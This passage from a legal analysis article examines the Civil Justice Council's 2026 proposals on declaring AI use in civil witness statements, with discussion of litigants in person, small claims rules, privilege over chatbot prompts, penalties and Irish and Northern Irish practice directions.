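Lawyers answer to a regulator for what they file, which is largely why the CJC was content to let them use AI without declaring it. Litigants in person, who conduct their cases without a lawyer, have no such regulator, but the working group's terms of reference excluded them. Under the February proposal, a solicitor who drafted a trial statement from notes would have had to sign a declaration about AI, while a litigant in person who wrote one with ChatGPT would not.

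### Why the working group left them out

In its interim report, the Civil Justice Council thought it would be particularly difficult to regulate how people without lawyers (litigants in person) use AI. It explained that its proposals for lawyers built on their professional duties, and that litigants in person have no similar framework. It did not want to discourage them from using AI, which may help people get access to justice. It also thought they would inevitably use it, often without knowing the risks and without meaning to mislead anyone.

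The group thought a declaration might at least warn judges, but conceded that the requirement "might of course be ignored". It expressed no settled view and suggested that the CJC might consider a further report.

The group also pointed out that unrepresented parties got the law wrong long before chatbots existed. Judges know this and rely less on these parties' legal arguments than on a lawyer's. That is a fair answer to the problem of invented cases, but it helps less with witness statements, which are harder to check.

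The judiciary acknowledged in its own guidance of October 2025 that chatbots "may be the only source of advice or assistance some litigants receive". A judge who thinks a litigant has used one may ask about it and what checks the litigant made, and remind them that they are responsible for what they file. This is sensible, but it depends on the judge suspecting that the litigant used a chatbot.

In its July update on the consultation, the working group recognised the "distinct and evolving challenges posed by litigants in person", Local Government Lawyer reported. Respondents had asked for guidance on the subject, although it was outside the group's remit. According to Legal Futures, the final report therefore called on the CJC and the Civil Procedure Rule Committee to consider such guidance "as a matter of urgency". Carolino adds that the Committee would then revise the planned practice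 direction as needed. Sir Colin Birss, who chaired the working group, became Master of the Rolls on 1 November and so now chairs both the CJC and the Committee.

### Clearer documents, and longer ones

In June 2026 Baroness Carr, the Lady Chief Justice and head of the judiciary of England and Wales, told a House of Lords committee that AI "can really help litigants in person have access to justice". According to CMS, she said many judges had told her they found these litigants' submissions more helpful and easier to digest when they had used AI.

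Sir Colin Birss made a similar point to a conference of legal regulators in the autumn. Rose (2026), in *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case*, reports that he said a real lawyer is far better than a chatbot, but that many people who use chatbots "would never see a real lawyer". He said these people often explained their case more clearly and made more relevant points with AI.

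Both judges are well placed to know what their colleagues think, but these are impressions, and they mostly concern argument rather than evidence. Being easy to read does not make a witness statement better evidence. In the warehouse fire example, the formal version read smoothly partly because the chatbot had removed the supervisor's doubts. Sir Colin also raised the possibility that AI could mask a litigant's lack of mental capacity. A judge who reads a fluent document may not realise that the person who filed it cannot follow the proceedings.

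AI also makes it easy to write too much. Shortly before the conference, Legal Futures reported on a litigant in person who filed a 300-page skeleton argument. Sir Colin suggested a limit of perhaps five pages for explaining the case, with as many exhibits as the party wants. He noted that the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeal already have page limits, and said he proposed to extend them to lower courts.

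A page limit has the advantage that nobody needs to find out who or what wrote the document. It would also do little harm to people who rely on AI, since chatbots are good at shortening text. But it would not prevent made-up cases, which take only one line to cite, or stop AI from turning a hazy recollection into a firm one within five pages. Unless the limit also covered witness statements, a party could presumably attach a long statement as an exhibit.

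There seem to be no published figures on how many litigants in person use AI, or how many claims they have brought with its help. The closest evidence is a review by Dr Holli Sargeant of Cambridge University for the Nuffield Foundation. According to *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (Jones, 2026), she analysed more than 3,800 queries that over 1,000 people had put to a legal tool running on GPT-4, and 70% of the queries contained no facts about the person's situation. Without those facts, a tool can only answer in general terms or guess, and a guess could do real damage if the user then asks the tool to draft a witness statement. Current models may be better at asking for missing facts. Sargeant also found public evaluation data for only seven of the 45 justice-system AI tools she examined, so the claim that AI helps litigants rests mostly on what judges and suppliers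 say.

The courts accept that paying for AI can be reasonable. In November 2026, a High Court judge let successful litigants in person recover the £1,488 they had spent on an AI legal research tool (Rose, 2026, *Court allows successful LiPs to recover cost of AI legal research tool*).

### False citations in *Taiwo v Homelets of Bath*

Wemimo Taiwo won a harassment claim in 2018 against Homelets of Bath, which had tried to evict her over five days in 2010. She then sought about £2 million in damages. The judge who heard the damages claim found that she had been fundamentally dishonest and dismissed the entire claim. She tried to appeal without a lawyer on the record. Emmanuel Diamond conducted much of the case as her litigation friend, a person who acts for someone without the mental capacity to run their own case.

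In *Wemimo Mercy Taiwo v Homelets of Bath Limited & Ors* [2025] EWHC 3173 (KB), the High Court rejected as "wholly untrue" Mr Diamond's account of how false citations had got into the appeal documents. Mr Justice Constable had asked for a copy of *Irani v Duchy Farm Kennels* [2020] EWCA Civ 405. Nobody could supply one because the case was, in his words, "no doubt falsely created by AI". Mr Diamond said that Mrs Taiwo had filed the document herself, with help from various people, while he had stepped back.

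An earlier skeleton argument, signed by Mr Diamond, cited another non-existent case, *Chapman v Tameside Hospital NHS Foundation Trust* [2018] EWCA Civ 2085. The judge noted that Google's AI Overview could reproduce the bogus reference. An honest litigant who searches for a chatbot's citation to check it may therefore get false confirmation from a second AI tool.

Mr Justice Constable said that false citations are "just as unsatisfactory" from a litigant in person as from a lawyer, although the sanction may differ. He added that a lawyer who secretly writes or reviews such a document for a litigant could face a misconduct referral or proceedings for contempt, as in *Ayinde*. According to Tanfield Chambers' *Landlords agent defeats 2 million harassment claim due to fundamental dishonesty*, the court made a costs order against Mrs Taiwo. It also made civil restraint orders, which limit a person's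 freedom to make further applications, against her and Mr Diamond. (The defendant's barrister belongs to those chambers.)

A declaration is unlikely to have helped, because someone who gave the court an untrue account of who prepared a document would probably not have been candid about the software. A page limit might have done more. The first grounds of appeal ran to five pages, but the skeleton arguments reached 36 pages in March 2025 and 52 in November, though the judge did not find that AI had written them all. The litigant in *Taiwo* had been found dishonest and may have had help from an unnamed lawyer, so the case is a poor guide to the typical litigant in person.

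The existing sanctions also apply to litigants in person who fabricate evidence. In July 2026 Mr Justice Linden restricted Amar Lodhia from bringing claims for three years and referred him to the Attorney General's Office for possible contempt proceedings. Solicitors Journal's *High Court imposes civil restraint order on Amar Lodhia over fabricated evidence* reports findings that he had doctored a court order and made false statements verified by statements of truth. Those findings did not depend on whether he had used AI.

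### Garfield AI's first trial

Garfield Law, the firm whose AI platform writes simple court documents, offers small and medium-sized businesses something between a lawyer and a chatbot for recovering debts of up to £10,000. When the SRA announced in May 2025 that it had authorised the firm, it said the system could not propose case law, which removes the most obvious source of invented citations. The system takes a step only if the client approves it.

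Garfield won its first trial on 14 May 2026 at Wandsworth County Court. A hospitality business owed about £7,000 to its client, Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance human resources consultant. According to Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*, she used Garfield for all the legal work before the trial, including four witness statements. A barrister, Dominic Li, presented the case at trial. The judge awarded her the full sum and dismissed a counterclaim. Legal Cheek puts her fees at around £400, while the business had both a solicitor and a barrister.

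Garfield's founder, Philip Young, said Ms Taquidir could not afford lawyers and the case would not have existed without the firm. This is easy to believe, because few solicitors could do much work for a share of the average sum Garfield recovers or resolves. The firm says its users have started more than 600 claims and it has recovered or resolved more than £500,000, which is roughly £800 for each claim started.

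The four witness statements are harder to assess. Li said that the case depended on the existence and terms of an oral agreement, so the judge had to decide what people had said to each other. In such evidence, the difference between "we agreed" and "I assumed we had agreed" matters a great deal. Young said the judge "must have been aware" of Garfield's role, and he took her silence about it as a compliment. Her silence is weak evidence that the statements were faithful, since no rule required her to ask how Garfield had prepared them, and nobody has published a comparison between the statements and what the witnesses told the system. The trial itself offers better reassurance. In Bar and Bench's *In a first, AI law firm helps HR consultant win trial*, Young describes a three-hour hearing with "extensive cross-examination", after which the judge took time to consider her decision.

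The February declaration would not have applied to this case because of a rule about small claims that the interim report does not mention. If it had applied, Garfield's solicitors could not have signed it, because their client's trial statement contained AI-generated content, the kind of evidence the working group had in mind.

### Which evidence rules apply to small claims

Most civil claims worth up to £10,000 go to the small claims track, although the limit is lower for personal injury and for tenants' claims about repairs. The Ministry of Justice's *Part 27* sets out a simplified procedure for small claims and excludes all of Part 32 (on evidence) except rule 32.1, which lets the court control what evidence it hears. In February the CJC proposed putting the declaration for ordinary claims into Part 32, so without a further change it would not have applied to small claims. PD 32's requirement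 that statements be in the witness's own words presumably does not apply to them either, because PD 32 supplements Part 32.

Small claims often involve no witness statements. The standard order under the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 27A* requires the parties only to exchange the documents they rely on. A judge deciding whether to order signed statements must consider the amount at stake, whether the parties have lawyers, and the need to avoid undue formality, cost and delay.

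| | Ordinary civil trial | Small claim |
|---|---|---|
| Written witness statements | The normal form of evidence in chief | Only if the judge orders them |
| Witness's own words | Required if practicable | No express requirement |
| Evidence on oath | Normal | Optional |
| Questions to the witness | Mainly from the other side | The judge may ask first, and may limit cross-examination |
| Experts | All of Part 35 applies | Permission needed, and the duty to the court applies, but most of Part 35 does not |

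Whether the October recommendation would apply to small claims depends on where the Rule Committee puts it. If the new practice direction supplements Part 32, the exclusion will probably prevent it from applying. The Committee could easily extend it to small claims by adding a sentence to the order for signed statements in PD 27A. An expert's declaration in PD 35 would probably need a similar addition.

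Part 22, which governs statements of truth, is not among the rules excluded from small claims, so someone who signs a dishonest statement in one can probably still face contempt proceedings.

### The choice between a duty and an exemption

The position of litigants in person above the small claims limit is unclear. Under the February version, the lawyer would have signed the declaration, so a statement prepared without a lawyer could not have needed one. Under the October version, the witness of fact makes the declaration. Read literally, that would cover people like Jason and Lucie Godwin, but the working group postponed the question of litigants in person, so the Rule Committee will have to decide.

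Suppose a tenant with dyslexia is suing for a £900 deposit. She types into a chatbot, "he said he would sort it when he got back from spain". The chatbot rewrites this as "The landlord agreed to return my deposit when he came back from Spain." He may have meant that, or he may have been promising to sort out their argument about the carpet. The tenant thinks the new sentence is much better than her own and files it.

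If the tenant had to declare that AI had not generated or influenced the content of her statement, she could not honestly sign. She could file what she wrote before using AI, find someone to write the statement for her, give up, or sign anyway. Tenants who read the form carefully would be the most likely to give up, while careless or dishonest ones would sign. So the duty would probably deter some honest people who need help with writing, although nobody has measured how many. New South Wales would be the place to measure this, because its declaration also applies to witnesses without lawyers.

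The CJC has already accepted much of this argument in the case of translation. It said in its interim report that it would not want to discourage appropriate use of AI by unrepresented parties who may have no access to a paid translator. Someone who cannot put their thoughts into writing is in a similar position, although a translated statement comes with a foreign-language original that the other side can check.

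Exempting the tenant also has drawbacks. No solicitor interviewed her, kept notes or asked what the landlord's exact words were, so hers is among the least-checked evidence a civil court receives. If the landlord had a solicitor and the case were larger, only his side would have to make a declaration. An exemption might also encourage a solicitor to let a client write the statement with a chatbot and then file it as the client's own unaided work.

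In a small claim with a hearing, the judge can check the tenant's sentence by asking her what the landlord said. PD 27A allows the judge to question her before anyone else does, and her answer is more useful than a declaration. An exemption is therefore quite safe where there is a hearing, but it would be much riskier without one. At present a judge can decide a small claim on the papers only if all the parties agree. After a pilot in six court centres, the Civil Procedure Rule Committee's *Proposed Amendment to CPR Part 27 and Practice Direction 27A* (2026) opened a consultation in May 2026 on removing this requirement. The consultation closed on 31 July.

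Local Government Lawyer's *CPR Committee consults on allowing judges to decide small claims* explains that paper decisions are based on the idea that some cases can be decided justly without oral evidence. But the judge has to identify those cases from the papers. The judge would obviously need to ask a question or two about "he said he would sort it", but apparently not about "the landlord agreed to return my deposit".

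As in *Godwin*, a short account of how the witness used AI would be more useful than a denial. A court form could ask for that account and a copy of anything the witness wrote before using it. The tenant could answer truthfully in two lines, and the judge would see the words about Spain. Some people would ignore the question, as the working group feared, and others might be afraid to answer honestly after what happened to the Godwins. The guidance would have to make clear to litigants and judges that needing help with writing is not a reason to doubt someone's evidence.

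The Civil Justice Council's *The Resolution of Small Claims* (2022) already includes a fact sheet on witness statements for litigants in person. The Council could add a few lines telling them to write down what they remember before using a chatbot, to keep that version, and to check that the chatbot has not made them sound more certain than they are.

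## The October 2026 final report and its test for witness statements

The Civil Justice Council published its final report, *Use of AI for the Preparation of Court Documents*, on 29 October 2026. Four months earlier, its working group had been unsure whether it could find a workable rule for witness statements. The report kept the declaration but proposed changing what the signatory denies and having the witness sign it instead of the lawyer.

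### Fifteen recommendations and a new practice direction

The report makes 15 recommendations, according to Local Government Lawyer. They fall into five groups, and nearly all of them need somebody else to act:

| Subject | What the CJC recommended | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' own documents | No general declaration, but clearer guidance on existing duties | Legal regulators |
| Courts' general approach to AI | A new practice direction | Rule Committee |
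| Fact witnesses | A declaration that AI has not generated or influenced the substantive content | Rule Committee |
| Experts | A declaration with enough detail to test the evidence, and revised guidance | Rule Committee and CJC |
| Litigants in person | Urgent work on guidance | CJC and Rule Committee |

The CJC wants the practice direction to take a "functional, risk-based approach to AI use", as quoted by Legal Futures. "Functional" presumably means that the rules would depend on what AI did to a document rather than which product was used. Copilot, for example, can number the paragraphs of a witness statement or rewrite them, and only the rewriting should concern a judge. "Risk-based" suggests stricter duties where a mistake would do more harm or be harder to spot. On that basis, a fact witness would make a declaration, but someone writing a skeleton argument would not.

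This is a better basis for a rule than a list of banned products, which would soon be out of date. But it leaves users to judge what the software has done to their text, and they often can't tell.

### Who signs, and for whose use of AI

The February version would have required the lawyer to vouch for whatever the witness had done at home. The October version instead requires the witness to vouch for what the lawyer did. The supervisor in the warehouse fire example knows whether they pasted their account into ChatGPT, but probably doesn't know how the solicitor's software produced paragraph 12.

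Press accounts differ on whether the declaration covers AI use by anyone or only by the witness. In the Legal Futures version, the witness declares that the statement "has not been prepared" with AI that generated or influenced its substance. In Carolino's version, witnesses declare only that they did not prepare it that way themselves, so the supervisor could honestly sign even if the solicitor had a chatbot write every word. The Legal Futures version suits the CJC's purpose far better, because the court wants the witness's own account, whoever typed it. It also means that the witness has to ask the solicitor about AI use, which few witnesses will think to do without an instruction on the form.

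In the Business and Property Courts, a firm cannot leave the whole question to the witness, because its lawyer must sign a certificate under PD 57AC. The published accounts of the final report do not mention the certificate about AI that the CJC proposed for ordinary claims in February, so the CJC has apparently dropped it. If so, when a solicitor uses AI to draft a statement in a road accident claim, the injured claimant will sign a declaration about it but the solicitor will not. Requiring each of them to sign a short declaration about their own use of AI would avoid this.

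### From the purpose of using AI to its effect

The February declaration was that AI "has not been used for the purposes of generating" the statement's content, including by altering or rephrasing it. The October version is that AI has not "generated or influenced" the statement's "substantive content". The working group said its focus was on "the result of such use, not on the use itself", and Carolino reports that the declaration would not stop anyone from using any particular tool.

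The change can favour the person who used AI. Suppose the solicitor asks a chatbot to draft the supervisor's statement, then deletes the draft and starts again from the interview notes. This would have been a problem under the February proposal, because the solicitor used AI for the forbidden purpose, but it is probably not one under the October test as long as nothing from the draft ended up in the statement.

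The October test can also be stricter than the February proposal. Suppose a program transcribes the supervisor's "can't say he took it in" as "can say", and nobody notices. The February proposal exempted transcription, so the lawyer could properly have signed the declaration. Under the October test, the error surely influences the substance, so the witness would be signing a false declaration, though in good faith.

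"Influenced" is wider than anything in the February wording, because AI can influence a statement without supplying any of its text. "Substantive" is narrower, because in February the CJC listed rephrasing as a form of generating even if the meaning stayed the same, and a change of style alone may not affect substantive content.

The February list of administrative uses may no longer be a separate exemption. The exemption applied only where the software did not generate "substantive content", and the CJC has in effect moved that condition into the declaration itself, which makes most of the list unnecessary. The Rule Committee would still do well to keep the list, because a nervous witness can follow "spell-checking is allowed" much more easily than a phrase about substance. APIL had asked for such help in April, and Legal Futures quotes its view that guidance on the line between administrative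 and generative use would be "extremely important".

### Which statements need a declaration

In February the CJC mainly distinguished statements for trial from all other statements. In October it distinguished them by who makes the statement. A witness of fact makes the declaration, but a lawyer who prepares and signs a statement makes it only when giving evidence as a witness of fact.

Most statements that lawyers sign are about the progress of the case. If a solicitor asks for more time because the defendant's documents arrived 12 days late, the dates are in the correspondence, and it makes no difference who wrote the sentences. But if a solicitor watched an elderly client sign a will that the family now disputes, the court needs to know what the solicitor saw and heard, so the solicitor would sign the declaration like anyone else.

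Some statements mix procedural matters with evidence about disputed facts. For example, a solicitor asking for more time may say that the other side's lawyer agreed to it on the telephone. If the other lawyer denies this, that part of the statement is evidence about a disputed conversation, and it would be sensible to make the declaration for it.

A more serious gap concerns second-hand evidence. Before trial, courts often accept a statement in which a solicitor relays what a client has said ("I am informed by Mr Khan that..."). The solicitor could have AI write up Mr Khan's account and sign it as a lawyer's statement without a declaration, although Mr Khan would need to make one if he signed the same account himself. PD 32 requires the solicitor to name Mr Khan as the source but not to keep to his words. The Bar Council's test, which depended on whether a passage dealt with a disputed fact,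 would have covered this.

The Bar Council seems to have got what it wanted on another point, because the published accounts do not limit the new declaration to trial statements. For example, a fact witness whose statement supports an application to freeze a bank account would apparently have to sign the declaration.

### Translation

In February the working group asked questions about machine translation but did not decide how to treat it. PD 32 already requires a party relying on a foreign-language statement to have it translated and to file the original. It also requires the translator to sign the original and certify that the translation is accurate.

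The final report does not seem to have changed this. According to Carolino, it recommended against any declarations about AI beyond those for fact witnesses and experts, which rules out a separate one for translation software. A program cannot certify a translation, so a person who knows both languages will still have to check it and sign for it.

Suppose the supervisor were Polish and wrote "tak jakby kiwnął głową", meaning that Dave sort of nodded. A poor translation program might translate this as "as if he had nodded", which suggests that he didn't nod. The supervisor could still sign the October declaration, because the evidence is the Polish text, which the software did not change. Anyone who reads Polish can compare the two versions, so the mistake is easy to correct.

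The order of work matters, though. A solicitor who speaks no Polish might interview the supervisor through a translation app, draft the statement in English and have software translate it into Polish for signature. Software would then have written every word of the "original". The statement may be accurate, but the supervisor could not honestly declare that AI had not generated its content, and the other side would have no genuine original to check.

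### Five uses of AI under the new test

The table compares five common uses of AI. Its answers are an interpretation of the reported wording, because the Rule Committee has not yet drafted anything.

| Use of AI | February: could the lawyer sign? | October: can the witness sign? | Is the October answer clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spell-checking the statement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transcribing the interview word for word | Yes | Yes, if the transcript is right | Mostly |
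| Summarising emails for the witness to read before the interview | Probably | Depends on how far the summary shaped the account | No |
| Suggesting questions for the interview | Probably | Probably, if the questions are open | No |
| Rephrasing the witness's answers | No | No, if the meaning changes | Only if the meaning changes |

Spell-checking is an easy case, unless the program replaces a misspelt word with the wrong one. Transcription is nearly as easy, and someone can remove the remaining doubt by checking the transcript against the recording.

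The email summary is a much harder case. The supervisor might prepare for the interview by reading an AI summary of 60 emails. On Wednesday evening, Dave had written in one of them, "Heard about the valve, will look Monday." The summary reads, "On Wednesday Dave acknowledged that the sprinklers were off." The supervisor had not been sure that Dave took in the warning, but now tells the solicitor that he did. The supervisor spoke every word of the answer and the solicitor recorded it faithfully, but the summary probably influenced it.

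Some of that influence would have come from the email anyway, which is the danger Mr Justice Leggatt described in *Gestmin*. But the email mentions a valve and leaves open how much Dave understood, and the summary removes that uncertainty. In the Business and Property Courts, PD 57AC requires a trial statement to list the documents the witness looked at to give the evidence. The summary ought to appear on that list, and the other side would learn more from that entry than from the declaration. The solicitor could avoid the problem by giving the supervisor the emails instead of the summary.

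With questions, the result depends on what AI suggested. "What happened when you went up to the office?" suggests nothing to the supervisor about what happened there. "How did Dave react when you warned him about the sprinklers?" suggests that the supervisor gave a warning, that it was about the sprinklers, and that Dave reacted. The misleading questions in the false-memory experiment by Chan and colleagues worked in much the same way. If a chatbot wrote the second question and the supervisor adopted the word "warned", AI has arguably influenced the evidence. A solicitor who thought of the same question without AI would do equal damage, but the declaration would still be true.

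Rephrasing was the clearest case in February but is now less clear. The chatbot's version of the supervisor's answer, which dropped "I can't say he took it in", clearly fails the October test. The light edit is more doubtful. It kept all the doubts and facts, so its substantive content is the same in the ordinary sense of the words. But the working group explained that the declaration was meant "to ensure that the evidence is given in their own words", and an accurate paraphrase is still not in the witness's own words. A cautious solicitor will assume that rephrasing remains forbidden. The Rule Committee could settle this by saying whether wording counts as substance in a witness statement.

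### The argument over "influenced"

Law360 reports that lawyers complain that uncertainty over the word could complicate the safeguards. They are worried about routine preparation and research. For example, a solicitor may use AI to put 4,000 documents in date order, to research the law on fire safety duties, or to decide which of five employees to interview first. Each of these could affect what the supervisor is asked, and so what the statement contains.

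The working group's point about results answers part of the complaint. If the documents are in the right order and the supervisor gives the same answers as before, AI has changed nothing and the witness can sign, however powerful the software was or heavily the solicitor relied on it. But focusing on results leaves unclear how indirect an influence can be and still count. Without the AI search, the solicitor might never have found Dave's email, and the supervisor would never have talked about it. AI influenced the statement in that sense, but it is more useful to say that the email influenced the statement and AI only found the email.

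Based on that difference, a rule could cover AI that supplied any words, facts or suggestions that reached the witness or the draft, but not AI that merely led somebody to a genuine document. It would then cover the email summary but not the search. It would also cover leading questions written by a chatbot, which seems right.

Even with a better definition, a witness asked to declare that AI did not influence their evidence often cannot know whether that is true. A supervisor who has absorbed the AI summary will sincerely believe that they always remembered Dave taking in the warning. On PD 57AC's account of memory, they may be unable to tell whether the summary influenced that belief. But they could quite easily say which AI output they read, and when.

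Ireland already has an alternative in Practice Direction HC142, which has applied in its High Court since 1 September 2026. A notice from DSBA, the Dublin solicitors' association, sets out the declaration that affidavits and witness statements must now contain near the beginning. The witness declares that generative AI has not been used "for the purposes of generating the substantive content", and the declaration then lists the same verbs as the CJC's interim report, from altering to rephrasing. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that administrative uses of AI do not prevent a witness from making the declaration.

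The Irish judges have therefore combined features of both English versions. The witness signs, as in the CJC's October version, but most of the wording comes from the February version. A witness can understand a list of verbs without a lawyer, and a ban on rephrasing leaves no doubt about the light edit. The drawback is that the declaration probably does not cover the email summary or the leading questions, since nobody preparing those used AI "for the purposes of" generating the statement. That may be acceptable, because a narrow declaration that witnesses understand is likely to produce more true answers than a wide one that they have to guess at, and PD 57AC already deals with leading questions and documents in the courts where it applies.

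### How a false declaration might come to light

Most false declarations would probably go unnoticed, because the other side receives only the finished statement. They are most likely to emerge in the witness box. An advocate might ask the supervisor what "nodded in acknowledgement" means, whether they would normally use the phrase, and who suggested it, and then ask whether they used ChatGPT. Many people will tell the truth when asked directly, as the complainant in *R v FGD* did, particularly if they didn't know they had done anything wrong.

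If a witness denies using AI, the denial may be hard to disprove. Formal phrasing is weak evidence, because people pick it up at work and solicitors often add it to statements. Phrases repeated across statements are better evidence. If three warehouse staff who claim not to have discussed the case all describe Dave as having "nodded in acknowledgement", the phrase probably came from a shared source, whether a person or an AI tool. Sometimes a statement also includes text left in by accident, such as a chatbot's closing offer to make it more persuasive.

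A first draft or chat log can prove much more, as the officer's instructions to Copilot did in *Gibson*. But a user can delete a conversation in seconds, and these records help only if somebody keeps them and the other side can get them.

Software that claims to recognise AI-written text cannot reliably show whether a statement meets the October test, although it needs only the statement. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written statements and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If AI wrote 100 of every 1,000 statements, the detector would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 45, so one in three accused witnesses would be innocent. These accuracy rates are generous for text that a solicitor has already tidied. The test also allows uses of AI that do not affect the substance, and analysing the style of a statement cannot show whether its first draft included a qualifier such as "sort of".

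Judges can make the same mistake when they rely on how a statement sounds. The New Law Journal has criticised a tendency in recent decisions to discount material because it appears to come from AI, without evidence to justify this, and warned of procedural unfairness. The risk is greatest for witnesses who write formally, including many who learned English as a second language. Judges have good reason to ask a witness about odd phrasing, but it is a poor reason to reject what the witness says.

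### Who can see the prompts

Legal privilege often protects the records that would settle the matter. In England and Wales, litigation privilege covers confidential communications that a party or its lawyers make mainly for a court case. Draft witness statements normally qualify, and serving the final version does not entitle the other side to the drafts. A solicitor's prompts to the firm's own AI system, and the system's replies, would very probably have the same protection.

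Privilege is less certain for the witness, because it belongs to the party and the supervisor in the fire case is not a party. If the supervisor consulted ChatGPT on their own initiative, before anyone had asked them for a statement, the conversation did not obviously involve a party or its lawyer. The other side might be able to ask the court to order the supervisor to produce it. The claim to privilege would be stronger if the solicitor had asked the supervisor to write a first draft.

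Privilege also depends on confidentiality, so the choice of tool can matter. If other courts adopted the Upper Tribunal's view that putting documents into an open tool waives privilege, most conversations on free chatbots would be unprotected. McCann FitzGerald's *Practice Direction HC142* describes a similar warning in the Irish direction about tools that are not private. It is debatable whether typing into a password-protected account makes something public, since people keep confidential letters in webmail without losing privilege. In practice, the Tribunal's approach would have uneven effects, because a law firm could use a secure system and keep its prompts private, while a witness with a free account might have to hand theirs over.

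Nobody seems to have tested the point in a dispute over a witness's chats. Ms Justice Roberts, an Irish judge quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *Judiciary to issue detailed practice note on AI*, said that no claim to privilege over documents generated in this way had yet arisen in Ireland, "but it may well arrive". She also thought people were using AI for witness statements rather more than might be helpful.

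Privilege does not protect communications that further a fraud, so a party who asked a chatbot to invent a conversation with Dave could probably not hide the request. But the other side would first need some evidence of the fraud, and the chat might be the only evidence. English courts also do not normally hold a claim of privilege against the party who makes it. An honest witness gains little from these protections, because the easiest way to support a declaration that the other side doubts is to show the drafts.

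### Penalties

The accounts of the final report mention no new penalty for a false declaration, but the existing maximum penalties are severe. CPR rule 32.14 treats a dishonest statement of truth as a possible contempt of court, which carries up to two years in prison. The rule would presumably cover the declaration if it is part of the witness statement. A solicitor who knew that the declaration was false could also be liable, because the rule extends to anyone who "causes" a false statement to be made. A witness who knowingly repeats the false declaration on oath at trial risks prosecution for perjury, which carries up to seven years in prison, if the point is material to the case.

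In practice, a witness would be unlikely to be held in contempt over a false declaration. The other side would need the court's permission to apply, which judges grant sparingly, and would then have to prove the contempt beyond reasonable doubt. The declaration's vague wording would make that even harder. If practising lawyers cannot agree on what "influenced" means, a lay witness can plausibly say they understood it differently, and an honest mistake is not contempt. A witness who had told a chatbot to rewrite their statement would find it much harder to claim that they had misunderstood the Irish wording.

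The lesser sanctions, such as excluding the statement or giving it less weight, matter more. Where PD 57AC applies, having the witness give evidence in chief orally is probably the best response to an honest mistake, because the court hears the witness's own words and no one loses a good claim for choosing the wrong spelling tool. Loss of credibility can be the harshest consequence, because a court that finds the supervisor lied about ChatGPT may also disbelieve the supervisor's true evidence about Dave.

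### Progress towards a rule

The recommendations have not changed any rule yet. The barrister Keers wrote in *Where the burden falls, Northern Ireland's new AI Practice Direction* on 1 December 2026 that they were with the Civil Procedure Rule Committee. Changes to the CPR usually take effect in April or October. An April 2027 start would leave the Committee only a few months to draft a practice direction, decide what "influenced" means and, if it chooses, consult, so October 2027 looks more realistic.

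Northern Ireland has moved faster. On 23 November its Lady Chief Justice, Dame Siobhan Keegan, signed a practice direction on AI that applies to civil cases in all its courts, though not in tribunals, from 6 January 2027. Keers explains that it lets people use AI without asking permission, requires new declarations from witnesses and experts, and expressly requires people who prepare pleadings and submissions to verify them. This division is close to the one the CJC recommended, but the direction also applies to litigants in person, whom the CJC left for later. Keers is concerned that they will have the same duties as everyone else but may not have the means to meet them.

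Courts in Northern Ireland may also order a party, witness, expert or lawyer to disclose whether they used AI, to what extent, and whether anyone verified the result, according to Irish Legal News' *Lady Chief Justice issues practice direction on the use of AI*. This power would help with much of the uncertainty in England, because a judge who doubts a declaration could ask for an explanation well before the trial. The direction also states that checking AI's work with another AI system is not enough. This rule is sensible for witness statements, since a second chatbot has no more information than the first about what the witness saw.

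The Rule Committee could learn from both neighbouring jurisdictions before it settles its wording. By the spring it should be able to ask Irish solicitors how many witnesses have refused to sign, what those witnesses had used AI for, and whether opponents have challenged any declarations.

The Committee will also have to decide how the rule applies to cases already in progress. The Northern Irish direction applies to them from its first day. PD 57AC applied to statements signed on or after a fixed date, and the Committee could do the same here. But a witness who signs in late 2027 may have put a first draft through ChatGPT in 2026, when no general rule prohibited it, and may have deleted the original. That witness could not honestly sign the declaration, or write a new statement from a memory unaffected by the AI's version. A short transitional provision letting such witnesses explain what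 they had done would save them from choosing between making a false declaration and giving no evidence.
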